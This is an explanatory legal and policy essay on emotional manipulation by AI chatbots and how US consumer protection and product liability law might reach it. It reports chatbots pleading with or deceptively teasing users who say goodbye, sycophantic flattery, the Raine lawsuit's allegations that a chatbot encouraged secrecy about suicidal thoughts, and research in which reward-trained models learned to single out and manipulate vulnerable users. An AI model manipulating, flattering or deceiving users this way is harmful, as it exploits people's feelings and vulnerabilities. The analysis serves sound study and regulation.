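# Emotional manipulation by AI chatbots under consumer protection and product liability law

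## What counts as emotional manipulation, and which laws could reach it

Emotional manipulation means influencing a person's choices through feelings such as guilt, fear or attachment, in a way that bypasses or weakens their judgement. The clearest examples among chatbots come from companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.ai, which companies build or market to sustain a friendly, romantic or supportive relationship with the user. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT also console and flatter users, some of whom come to treat them as confidants.

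Neither the United States nor the European Union has a single law on manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that rules against it are scattered across contract, injury, competition, consumer and employment law, which makes a common legal account hard to build. Depending on the rule a court or regulator applies, the same chatbot message might be a deceptive trade practice, a product defect, an AI practice the EU prohibits, or speech the US Constitution protects.

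### Persuasion, deception, coercion, manipulation

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed. Here are four invented replies that might keep her in the app:

- "You wanted to finish that cover letter tonight, and only the last paragraph is left." This is persuasion. She gets a reason, she can check it, and she may find it too weak.
- "If you log off now, you'll lose the draft." The app saves drafts automatically, so this is deception: it works by planting a false belief.
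- "Log off and I'll send this chat to your sister." This is coercion. Her judgement works perfectly well, and she stays because the threat has removed every acceptable alternative.
- "I'll be hurt if you leave me now." This is emotional manipulation. She is free to go, and she has learned nothing that bears on whether she should sleep, but leaving now feels unkind.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team, make much the same distinctions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They and Carroll's group both treat deception as a special case of manipulation. American consumer law has a separate test for deception, so it is useful to distinguish the two for legal purposes, even though one message can be both. For example, a chatbot that says "I'll be hurt" can be manipulating the user while also implying that it has feelings.

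Manipulation does not have to be hidden, though sources disagree on this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as often covert. Carroll and colleagues go further and think covertness is probably required. They call influence that a person notices and does not accept coercion. On their view, the bedtime message would not be manipulation, since nothing about it is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) is more persuasive. People call guilt trips and nagging manipulation even though both are hard to miss and the target usually knows exactly what the other party wants.

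Empty threats are harder to classify. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a study of how companion apps reply to goodbyes, describes role-play lines in which the character grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go. Forceful and threatening language counts as coercion under the definition in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). But the character cannot physically restrain the user. If the line keeps someone in the conversation, it does so through feeling, so De Freitas and colleagues sensibly count it as emotional manipulation.

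The definition might also be too broad. Graphic warnings about smoking work by causing fear, and hardly anyone objects to them. The philosopher Robert Noggle's answer, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an emotion, like a belief, can be wrong for the situation. Fear is a fitting response to lung cancer, but guilt towards a program that will greet her just as warmly in the morning seems unfitting. Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, and the bedtime message fits that account as well, because it makes leaving emotionally harder. The dispute is unsettled, and some doubt that any definition covers every case. Sunstein thinks lawmakers can manage with an approximate definition, so long as it identifies the forms worth regulating.

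### The goodbye case and the long-conversation case

In the goodbye case, a woman pays a monthly subscription for a companion chatbot. Late one evening she tells it she is going to bed. The chatbot says it will be hurt if she leaves, so she keeps chatting. The only consequence for her is some lost sleep, but the same thing happens to a great many other subscribers.

De Freitas and colleagues took the reply "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" from an app on the market. In their experiment, people who received that message stayed for 42 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a plain goodbye. This was a single chat with paid participants, so the figures may not carry over to real subscribers, but a difference of 26 seconds per person would add up to about 7,200 hours over a million goodbyes. Many companion companies earn money from advertising, subscriptions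 and in-app purchases, all of which benefit when people stay longer.

In the long-conversation case, a man first uses a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks, then over months confides his despair to it, which the chatbot validates. When he thinks of telling his family, the chatbot discourages him and presents itself as the one that understands. He then seriously harms himself.

This example is based on the allegations about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the chatbot affirmed his most self-destructive thoughts "to keep Adam engaged", told him that it knew him better than his brother did ("Still listening. Still your friend."), and urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family. No court has yet tested those claims at trial. OpenAI says it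 trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines, but that some safeguards may not take effect in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The man in the example is an adult, so the special rules for minors do not decide his case.

The two cases differ in more than scale. The subscriber can point to one message, but almost any single reply to the man might pass for sympathy, and the harm, if the chatbot caused it, comes from the replies' accumulation. In the forthcoming *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) make the related point that a user's vulnerability can develop through the conversations themselves, which fits badly with laws that rely on identifying vulnerable groups in advance.

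### How a chatbot is made, and who controls each layer

The sentence about being hurt came out of several layers of work, which different people may control. Probably nobody at the company wrote the sentence itself.

A developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic first pretrains a neural network on an enormous body of human text until it is good at predicting what comes next. That text includes novels, which are full of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulation is hard to filter out because it can be so subtle. Teo and colleagues say that human-like qualities often arise from the language itself, without anyone designing them in.

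The developer then shapes this raw model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, the responses receive scores called reward signals, and the engineers update the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A reward signal can reflect accuracy or safety, a rating from a person or another program, or the thumbs-up that users click. The developer chooses the signals and how much each one counts.

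Next, a company puts the model into a product and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words. Berrick and Gray (2025), of the Future of Privacy Forum, quote one in *Concepts in AI Governance* in which Anthropic told its Claude Opus 4 model never to begin by calling a question good, great or fascinating. A company that makes companion chatbots could just as easily write a prompt for a needy character. Memory stores details from earlier conversations for use in later ones, sometimes at the user's request and sometimes without it. The app adds notifications, payment screens and any monitoring the company carries out.

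OpenAI controls all of these layers in ChatGPT, but in other products control may be split among several parties. De Freitas and colleagues built "Jessie", the companion in their experiment, by putting their own web app around OpenAI's GPT-4, and a start-up can do the same with a model it didn't train. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, notes in its resolution on AI companions that users as well as companies may create the characters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a ranking in which the company's hard rules override requests from app developers and users, but the Model Spec covers only the model and leaves out features such as memory. A court deciding who was responsible for the goodbye message might therefore find that the model developer's training produced the habit, the app company instructed the model to act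 as a devoted girlfriend, and the user picked the character.

### When nobody wrote the message

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and users found that the updated model endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests). Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but a small trial with users went well. People at OpenAI chose the reward signal, read the test results and approved the release, though by the company's account nobody wanted a manipulative chatbot.

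Carroll and colleagues handle such cases by separating incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to manipulate if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent, in their sense, only if an observer can understand it as planning how its behaviour serves some objective, and they concede that researchers have no agreed way to measure this. Some philosophers require less than intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting her way and recklessness about how she gets it. By that standard, a company that trains its chatbot for engagement without ever checking how the chatbot obtains it could be responsible for manipulation that nobody planned.

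Courts and regulators can assess manipulation without establishing what a program intends. They can examine the maker's purpose, as shown by its internal targets, emails and choice of reward signals. They can examine the design, such as how the product responds when a user says goodbye, regardless of what anyone intended. Or they can examine the effect on users. The FTC covers all three in its inquiry into seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies. It asks how the firms make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test and monitor for negative impacts.

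Intent, design and effect may point to different conclusions about whether a chatbot is manipulative. OpenAI has publicly committed itself to optimising responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time in the app that does the user no good. A plaintiff could accept that statement as true and still challenge the chatbot's design. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A regulator who counts manipulative messages and one who measures their effects could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

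Most American law on deceptive practices does not require proof of intent, but courts still treat it as key evidence, according to work that Carroll and colleagues cite. Intent can also affect damages. In October 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. TIME (2025) reported that the change could increase the damages.

### Who may sue, and what they must prove

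In public enforcement, a government body brings the case on the public's behalf. In the United States, that body is usually the FTC or a state attorney general, the state's chief law officer. In the EU, it is mostly national authorities. They don't need an injured client to bring a case. In private enforcement, the person who suffered the loss sues, or their family if they have died, or a class of customers with the same complaint.

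| Route | Who brings the case | What they must prove | Must harm have occurred? | What a win can bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public enforcement of consumer law | FTC, state attorney general or European consumer authority | A deceptive or unfair practice | Usually not; a likelihood of deception or injury can be enough | Orders to stop or change; sometimes refunds and penalties |
| Public enforcement of the EU AI Act's ban | Mostly national authorities | A prohibited manipulative practice | Significant harm, actual or likely | Removal from the market; fines |
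| Private consumer suit | A customer or a class of customers | The practice and the customer's own loss | Yes, usually lost money | Refunds and court orders; damages under some statutes |
| Negligence | The injured person or his family | Careless conduct that caused the injury | Yes | Mainly damages |
| Strict product liability | The injured person or his family | A defect that caused the injury | Yes | Mainly damages |

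To prove negligence, an injured person must show that the maker owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and so caused their injury. Emails showing that managers launched the chatbot despite testers' doubts could help prove this. Under strict liability, the maker is liable if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury, however careful the maker was. The difference is smaller in practice than in theory, because many American courts judge a design by whether a safer version was feasible at acceptable cost, and a company that passed up such a version will often look careless too. For strict liability, a court must also first decide whether a chatbot is a "product" at all, which is mostly unnecessary for negligence.

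Lawyers therefore plead both product liability and negligence. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. It also includes claims for wrongful death, on behalf of Adam's estate, and under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Raines seek damages and an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to install safeguards. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes combining product liability with negligence as typical of the recent chatbot suits.

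The goodbye case would make a weak injury suit. A lost hour of sleep is worth less than the filing fee, and neither negligence nor strict liability ordinarily compensates people for wasted time alone. But a regulator can combine many small losses in one case, and subscribers might sue together to recover their fees. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property and can win restitution or an injunction, but not damages. In the long-conversation case, the injury is serious enough to justify years of litigation, and the hardest issue will probably be whether the chatbot caused it.

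A regulator can also act in that kind of case, without having to establish what caused one man's breakdown. Kentucky's attorney general has sued a companion company for allegedly failing to protect minors. California and New York have enacted statutes for companion chatbots. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, operators must disclose that the user is not talking to a human and must have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. An enforcer can show that an operator lacks a protocol without proving manipulation.

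The remedies also involve changing different parts of the chatbot. Two days after it finished releasing the sycophantic update, OpenAI reduced the sycophancy by editing the system prompt, and then took about a day to restore the earlier model. An order to change the reward signal would require retraining the model.

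## How chatbots manipulate users, and how training leads to it

Retraining a chatbot with a new reward signal would help only if the old signal caused the manipulation. There is good evidence that a reward signal can cause flattery. Researchers have measured chatbots' manipulative replies to users' goodbyes unusually closely, but nobody has established what causes them.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

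Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues searched the records of two chatbot services and an earlier experiment and found a farewell in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations. Among the longest conversations, the share was more than half. The most engaged users therefore tend to announce that they are leaving, which gives an app the chance to respond before they go.

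The researchers then sent 1,200 goodbyes from simulated users to six popular companion apps, 200 to each. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote four chatty messages, and the researchers followed them with a stock line such as "It's time for me to head out." At five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37%) were manipulative, though an earlier abstract gave 43%. Of these five, PolyBuzz had the highest rate, at 59%, and Chai the lowest, at 13.5%. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

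These rates come from first encounters, because each conversation began with a new account or a fresh chat. A companion that a subscriber has talked to for months might plead more or less often.

Two coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and De Freitas and colleagues tested five of them on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, the researchers' own companion chatbot. They then said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a goodbye and its reply, and rated whether they would consider giving up such an app. The table compares the audit and the two experiments.

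| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
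| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | – | – | – |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.)

Every manipulative reply kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The abstract's much-quoted "up to 14x" refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" line. They sent 3.6 on average, which sounds less dramatic, and stayed 82 seconds longer. The plea from the goodbye case was the least effective of the five.

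After the chat, participants rated how much anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they had felt, and the researchers tested which of these feelings statistically accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for it after the "one more thing" reply. Anger was associated with more messages and more words but not with more time, which suggests that people scolded Jessie and then left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for the extra engagement.

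The lack of guilt doesn't fit well with the idea that these messages are guilt trips. De Freitas and colleagues had half expected it, because guilt usually requires an established relationship and their participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Participants also gave their ratings afterward, and someone who has just stayed for five minutes may infer from that that she was curious.

The conversations suggest a simpler explanation, that people keep replying out of politeness. The researchers read 250 exchanges in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the answer was polite. After "I need you", more than half of those who wrote back did so politely. One participant assured Jessie, "You have been more than enough", though another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to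 stop existing lol". A woman who stays up because it feels rude to leave her companion would fit this pattern.

Some of the extra seconds may come from leaving the conversation open rather than from the emotional appeal. The neutral reply wished the user a calm and peaceful day, which closes a conversation, while the manipulative replies left it open. The researchers did not test a friendly, open-ended reply such as "Anything else on your mind?", which might also have kept people for a while.

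Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared chats of 5 and 15 minutes before the goodbye. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both, so it seems not to need a bond. Whether pleas like "I need you" grow stronger over months is a separate matter, and ten minutes' difference can't settle it. (All three experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had filed their plans for the analysis in advance. The abstract counts four.)

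The figures on quitting suggest that customers might punish only clumsy manipulation, which weakens the argument that regulation is unnecessary because customers will punish manipulation themselves. People who read "I need you" or the line about restraint were more inclined to quit, warn others, hold the company liable and think it deserved to be sued. People who read "I want to say one more thing" rated it as manipulative but were no more inclined to do any of this than people who read a neutral reply. A company that watched its cancellations closely would have reason to drop the pleading and keep the teaser, which is also the tactic that worked best.

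The liability ratings are weak evidence of actual liability, because participants gave a rating of 58 out of 100 even to a chatbot that had only answered "Okay. That's all for now."

When a chatbot says it has one more thing to tell the user, that thing may not exist until the user asks for it, because the chatbot composes its messages one at a time. Television series have used cliffhangers for decades, so it is fair to ask whether such a teaser is manipulation at all, but a television writer usually has a next episode. The teaser therefore looks much more like deception than "I'll be hurt if you leave", which doesn't promise information that the user must stay to get.

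### Dark patterns in the rest of the app

A dark pattern is a design that benefits a business by steering users into choices they would not otherwise make. The term comes from websites, where the design is typically a button or a pre-ticked box. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) extended it to chatbots in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology. They collected dark patterns from earlier research, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. This left 37 patterns in five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading users, prolonging engagement, faking a social or emotional connection, and pushing people to pay.

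When a user said they wanted to share a secret, Meta's chatbot replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although people at the company may be able to read the chats. After a long session, ChatGPT shows a pop-up that suggests taking a break, with "keep chatting" on a large black button and the option to stop in small plain text below. Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that he could view only after upgrading. Replika's manipulation relied on both the conversation and the payment screen, so testing the language model alone would miss part of it.

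The list works best as a checklist, because Joshi and colleagues set out to find patterns that are possible in chatbots, and their examples do not measure how common each one is. They found no actual cases of at least two patterns: showing adverts to users at their most vulnerable moments, and making users pay to avoid losing something they already have. The list also includes hallucination, where a chatbot confidently makes something up. Hallucination can mislead users, but a lawyer would want to treat it separately, because it is hard to see how it benefits the business and most companies spend a lot of money trying to get rid of it.

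They write that 21% of responses in the farewell study implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot, but that is 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all the replies from the five apps.

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) counted 276 dark patterns in five companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. From a list of more than 130 companion apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the character. In November 2025 one researcher followed a script through each app in three rounds, first signing up, then using the free features, then buying and cancelling a subscription. Two researchers independently annotated the recordings of the second and third rounds. Of the dark patterns they found, 87 concerned information, such as unclear prices or claims that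 a character has "infinite" memory. Another 100 concerned choices, most often a big "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The remaining 89 fitted neither category, such as a video advert that HiWaifu plays every time the user opens a chat.

The figure of 276 is hard to interpret because it counts annotations. A small "X" and an unskippable advert count equally, and an app with more screens offers more to annotate. The annotators disagreed about 12% of the 89 unclassified cases, often over what counts as ordinary marketing. The audit also covers only a new user's first days with five apps, while *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) identified 489 apps.

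Most of the 276 have little to do with emotional manipulation, and a regulator could challenge them under familiar rules about pricing and subscriptions. The closest match to the goodbye case was a single test message in which the researchers said they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's and Replika's characters asked why. HiWaifu's tried to make the user feel a little guilty before walking away, and Paradot's sent a picture of itself with a blank expression. Rauh and colleagues concede that one message per app is anecdotal, but it shows that such pleas can appear when money is at stake.

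*AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the same group, the AI Accountability Lab, goes further and treats the use of known dark patterns as sufficient evidence that the designers intended to manipulate. That does not follow from the audit, which used a definition that disregards intent and examined screens rather than internal emails. The inference is reasonable for a large "subscribe" button, because somebody designed it, but much weaker for a sentence that a language model composed.

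### Flattery and what it does to judgement

The long-conversation case has no goodbye in it and hardly any buttons. The man's trouble is that the chatbot keeps agreeing with him.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advice-givers. The models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

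A preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), with the same title, describes two of the experiments. In one, 804 people read a dilemma in which online readers had judged the protagonist to be wrong, along with an AI reply that either took the protagonist's side or agreed with the readers. In the other, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the first experiment, at about 2 and 1.5 points, but the results from the real quarrels are the relevant ones for real users.

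The half-point effect is modest, but it came from one short conversation about a low-stakes quarrel, and it hardly varied with participants' personality, demographics or attitudes to AI. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible. This complicates the usual view that chatbots are fine for most people and only a small, vulnerable minority needs protection.

The preprint compares two chatbots, so some of the difference may come from the blunter one changing people's minds. It also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. The "dependence" in its title is milder than the word suggests. Participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, as people might with any good professional.

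In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher, and this is the result that matters most for how companies train models. The same replies made participants more stubborn, presumably without their noticing.

### Seconds, weeks and months

The effects described so far all appeared within minutes. There is less evidence about longer periods, and some of it is positive. In an earlier experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. The conversations reduced their loneliness, mainly because they felt heard. Any rule that treats a chatbot's warmth as suspect in itself would put this benefit at risk.

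The evidence on heavy use is more worrying but also less certain. Joshi and colleagues write that extensive interaction can increase loneliness and isolate people, and cite *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 people by Fang, Liu and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but each participant decided how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. Because the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, the trial can't show whether heavy use caused these outcomes or lonely people chose to use the chatbot more, and a defence lawyer would point this out.

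A more direct test is to vary the chatbot's behaviour. Rauh and colleagues cite work by Kirk, Davidson and others (2026) in which users felt more distress at separation when the model was more "relationship-seeking", meaning that it acted more as if it wanted a bond. If this is right, a developer can raise or lower users' attachment by changing how the model behaves. Stronger attachment would make a chatbot's plea to stay harder to refuse, though attachment alone is not an injury.

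The harm in the long-conversation case is terrible, but the evidence that a chatbot can cause it consists mostly of individual stories. Nobody has run an experiment on anything like this case, and nobody should, because it would mean assigning distressed people to months of having a chatbot validate their despair. The evidence will have to come from chat logs, medical records and expert witnesses, one person at a time. For manipulative goodbyes, there is good experimental evidence of a small effect, but De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they cause any lasting psychological harm.

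### How a reward signal can teach manipulation

Suppose a company rewards its model whenever a user clicks thumbs-up. Some answers will be more flattering than others, partly by chance, and if those get more clicks, many rounds of training will make the model habitually flattering. This can happen without any engineer noticing that the successful answers were the flattering ones. Cheng and colleagues showed experimentally that ordinary people do rate such answers higher, which had previously been speculation.

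Users differ, however, and this is where training can do something nastier. Imagine a needy reply that raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 50 percentage points among 2% of users, and lowers it by 10 points among everyone else, who find it creepy. (The numbers are invented.) A model that used the reply on everybody would lose clicks:

0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.1 = −0.088 per conversation.

A model that used it only on the susceptible 2% would gain:

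0.02 × 0.5 = +0.01 per conversation.

The gain is tiny, but training reinforces whatever raises the reward, and a model can often infer what kind of user it is talking to, since lonely people, for example, tend to mention that they are lonely. The model can therefore end up manipulating the 2 users in 100 who are least able to resist while behaving well with the rest. A company that looked only at average ratings would see a slight improvement.

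In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and trip booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with the rest. One trained model advised a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. Adding safety training, or having a second model filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

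The simulated users were language models too, and the researchers had decided in advance which of them would be susceptible and what those users would reward. The result shows that training can produce a chatbot that finds and exploits vulnerable users, if such users exist and reward being exploited, but it is not evidence that any company's chatbot does this. Real users may give weaker or more confusing signals than simulated ones, but a real product has far more conversations to learn from.

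Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond thumbs-up buttons. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liang and others in which training on human ratings made models more likely to recommend products more favourably than their internal assessments warranted. Those ratings need not come from customers, because paid raters can also prefer confident, agreeable answers.

The signal a company trains on affects which tactics its chatbot learns. Thumbs-up clicks would probably favour flattery and discourage pleas such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", since few people would click thumbs-up on a reply they find clingy. Minutes in the app would favour anything that keeps a chat going, including pleading. If the signal were subscription renewals, the results on intent to quit suggest that the pleading would fade and the teasers would survive. These are inferences from short experiments,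 and a model trained on millions of renewals might find tactics that nobody has thought to test. But they give a court a reason to ask exactly which signal the company used. Asking whether it optimised for engagement is too vague, because a company can truthfully answer no while training on a signal that has much the same effect.

None of this proves that reward signals explain the goodbye messages in apps on the market. De Freitas and colleagues say the messages could also come from the developer's instructions or from side effects of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. A companion playing a jealous girlfriend may beg the user to stay because jealous girlfriends in novels do. Flourish's clean record shows that a company can sell a companion app without such messages, but not what the company did differently. Finding out would require access to the training data and system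 prompts, which so far only the companies have.

### The GPT-4o episode

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI reversed within days. The update combined the thumbs-up signal with better use of memory and fresher data. By OpenAI's account, each change had looked beneficial on its own, and memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI's usual pre-launch tests did not measure sycophancy. A small trial with users succeeded, which is unsurprising in hindsight because people like sycophantic answers. The doubts of some expert testers were better evidence than the trial, but the company overruled them.

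This is strong but not conclusive evidence about the mechanism. OpenAI had no obvious reason to blame its own reward signal if the cause lay elsewhere, but it changed several things at once and has published its conclusions without the data behind them.

GPT-4o could still be sycophantic after OpenAI undid the update. For their hypothetical dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which a version of GPT-4o sided with someone whom human readers had judged to be in the wrong, and they found such cases easily. GPT-4o is also the model at issue in the Raines' lawsuit and several others.

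Many users loved GPT-4o all the same. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI permanently withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Joshi and colleagues report that some users were badly distressed, and quote one who called the withdrawal "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond".

They also warn that a company could in theory exploit such a bond by making people pay to keep a model they are attached to. For the six months between those two dates, a subscription was the only way to keep using GPT-4o in ChatGPT. There is no sign that OpenAI planned this as a pressure tactic. Customers had begged for the model's return, and running an old model costs money. But users attached to GPT-4o had to pay to keep it whatever OpenAI intended, so a test based on effects would treat this the same as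 deliberate exploitation.

People also mourn cancelled television series and closed pubs, so the grief does not prove that GPT-4o had manipulated anyone. But it does make it harder for a regulator to order a manipulative companion off the market, because a sudden withdrawal would do the most harm to the users most attached to it, who are the people the order is meant to protect.

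## US federal law on deceptive and unfair practices

A nationwide order to change or withdraw a manipulative chatbot would most likely come from the FTC. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress deliberately left those terms open, and the FTC has applied them to practices as varied as diet-pill adverts and careless data security. AI products are not exempt. Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and a practice is illegal if it meets either one. Individuals cannot sue under Section 5, so they rely on state consumer statutes, many of which borrow its wording.

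### Deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. There must be:

- a representation, omission or practice
- that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances
- and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices about a product.

The FTC does not have to show that a practice deceived a particular customer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes in comments to the agency. It does not have to prove a motive either. Both points help the FTC when a chatbot manipulates a user who says goodbye, because probably nobody at the company wrote the chatbot's reply.

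On its face, "I'll be hurt if you leave" is a claim that the chatbot has feelings. The company would answer that the line is fiction, like a character's dialogue in a video game. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint filing by those two advocacy groups and EFF, makes the broader argument that Section 5 covers what a company claims about its product but not the content of an expressive product. On that view, an advert for "a companion with real feelings" could be deceptive, but the companion's own words could not.

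The FTC has not kept to that line in the past, and in at least two cases the alleged deception lay partly in messages inside the product. In 2016, the operators of the dating site Ashley Madison settled FTC charges that they used fake profiles of women to lure men into paid memberships. In 2024, the makers of NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, agreed to pay $5 million. The FTC and Los Angeles prosecutors alleged that the app sent users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from real people, then sold them subscriptions that would supposedly reveal the sender. Users in both cases thought a human was writing to them, however, while the woman in the goodbye case knows that she is talking to software.

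That makes the second element difficult. If a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC asks how reasonable members of that group would understand the message, so it would judge claims about a companion marketed to lonely people by how a reasonable lonely person would understand them. Sayyed (2026), who directed the agency's policy office from 2018 to 2021, points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that where an implied claim is not reasonably clear from the words themselves, the FTC must show how consumers actually understand it, for example with a survey. A survey of subscribers might find that some believe the chatbot is hurt, some don't, and many have never thought about it. The FTC would also have to show that the claim is false, and a chatbot's lack of feelings would be hard to prove in court.

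De Freitas and colleagues showed that chatbots' pleas keep people in the chat. This makes materiality look easier to establish, but it doesn't show that a false belief kept them there, which is what deception law is concerned with. A plea can work on someone who doesn't believe it, since a person can be polite to a program without thinking it has feelings.

The teaser "I want to say one more thing" would make a better deception case, because the FTC could check whether the chatbot had anything more to say. It also resembles NGL's alleged practice of stirring up curiosity about something that did not exist.

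The agency could also challenge a chatbot's advertising instead of its conversations. Sayyed regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, a vague boast that nobody takes literally, and "always on your side" would probably count as puffery too. But a claim that an app reduces loneliness can be true or false, so the company needs evidence for it before advertising.

### Unfairness

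Unfairness suits manipulation better in principle, because it doesn't require a false belief. The test is strict, however, for historical reasons. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television adverts for sugary foods aimed at children, and Congress responded by cutting back the agency's powers, an episode that Keith Fentonmiller recalls in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026). The FTC narrowed its own definition of unfairness in 1980, and in 1994 Congress wrote a version of it into the statute, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). A practice is unfair only if:

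- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
- they cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

In the goodbye case, the injury could be lost time, a renewed subscription or distress.

Lost time is the most obvious injury. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. But a million pleas might take up 7,200 hours, which at $10 an hour are worth $72,000, or about 7 cents per goodbye. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a case about fraudulent cheques, a federal appeals court counted the time and trouble people spent getting their money back as part of their injury. Those people were undoing payments they had never authorised, though, and it is harder to argue that someone has lost an evening by spending it with an app they chose to use.

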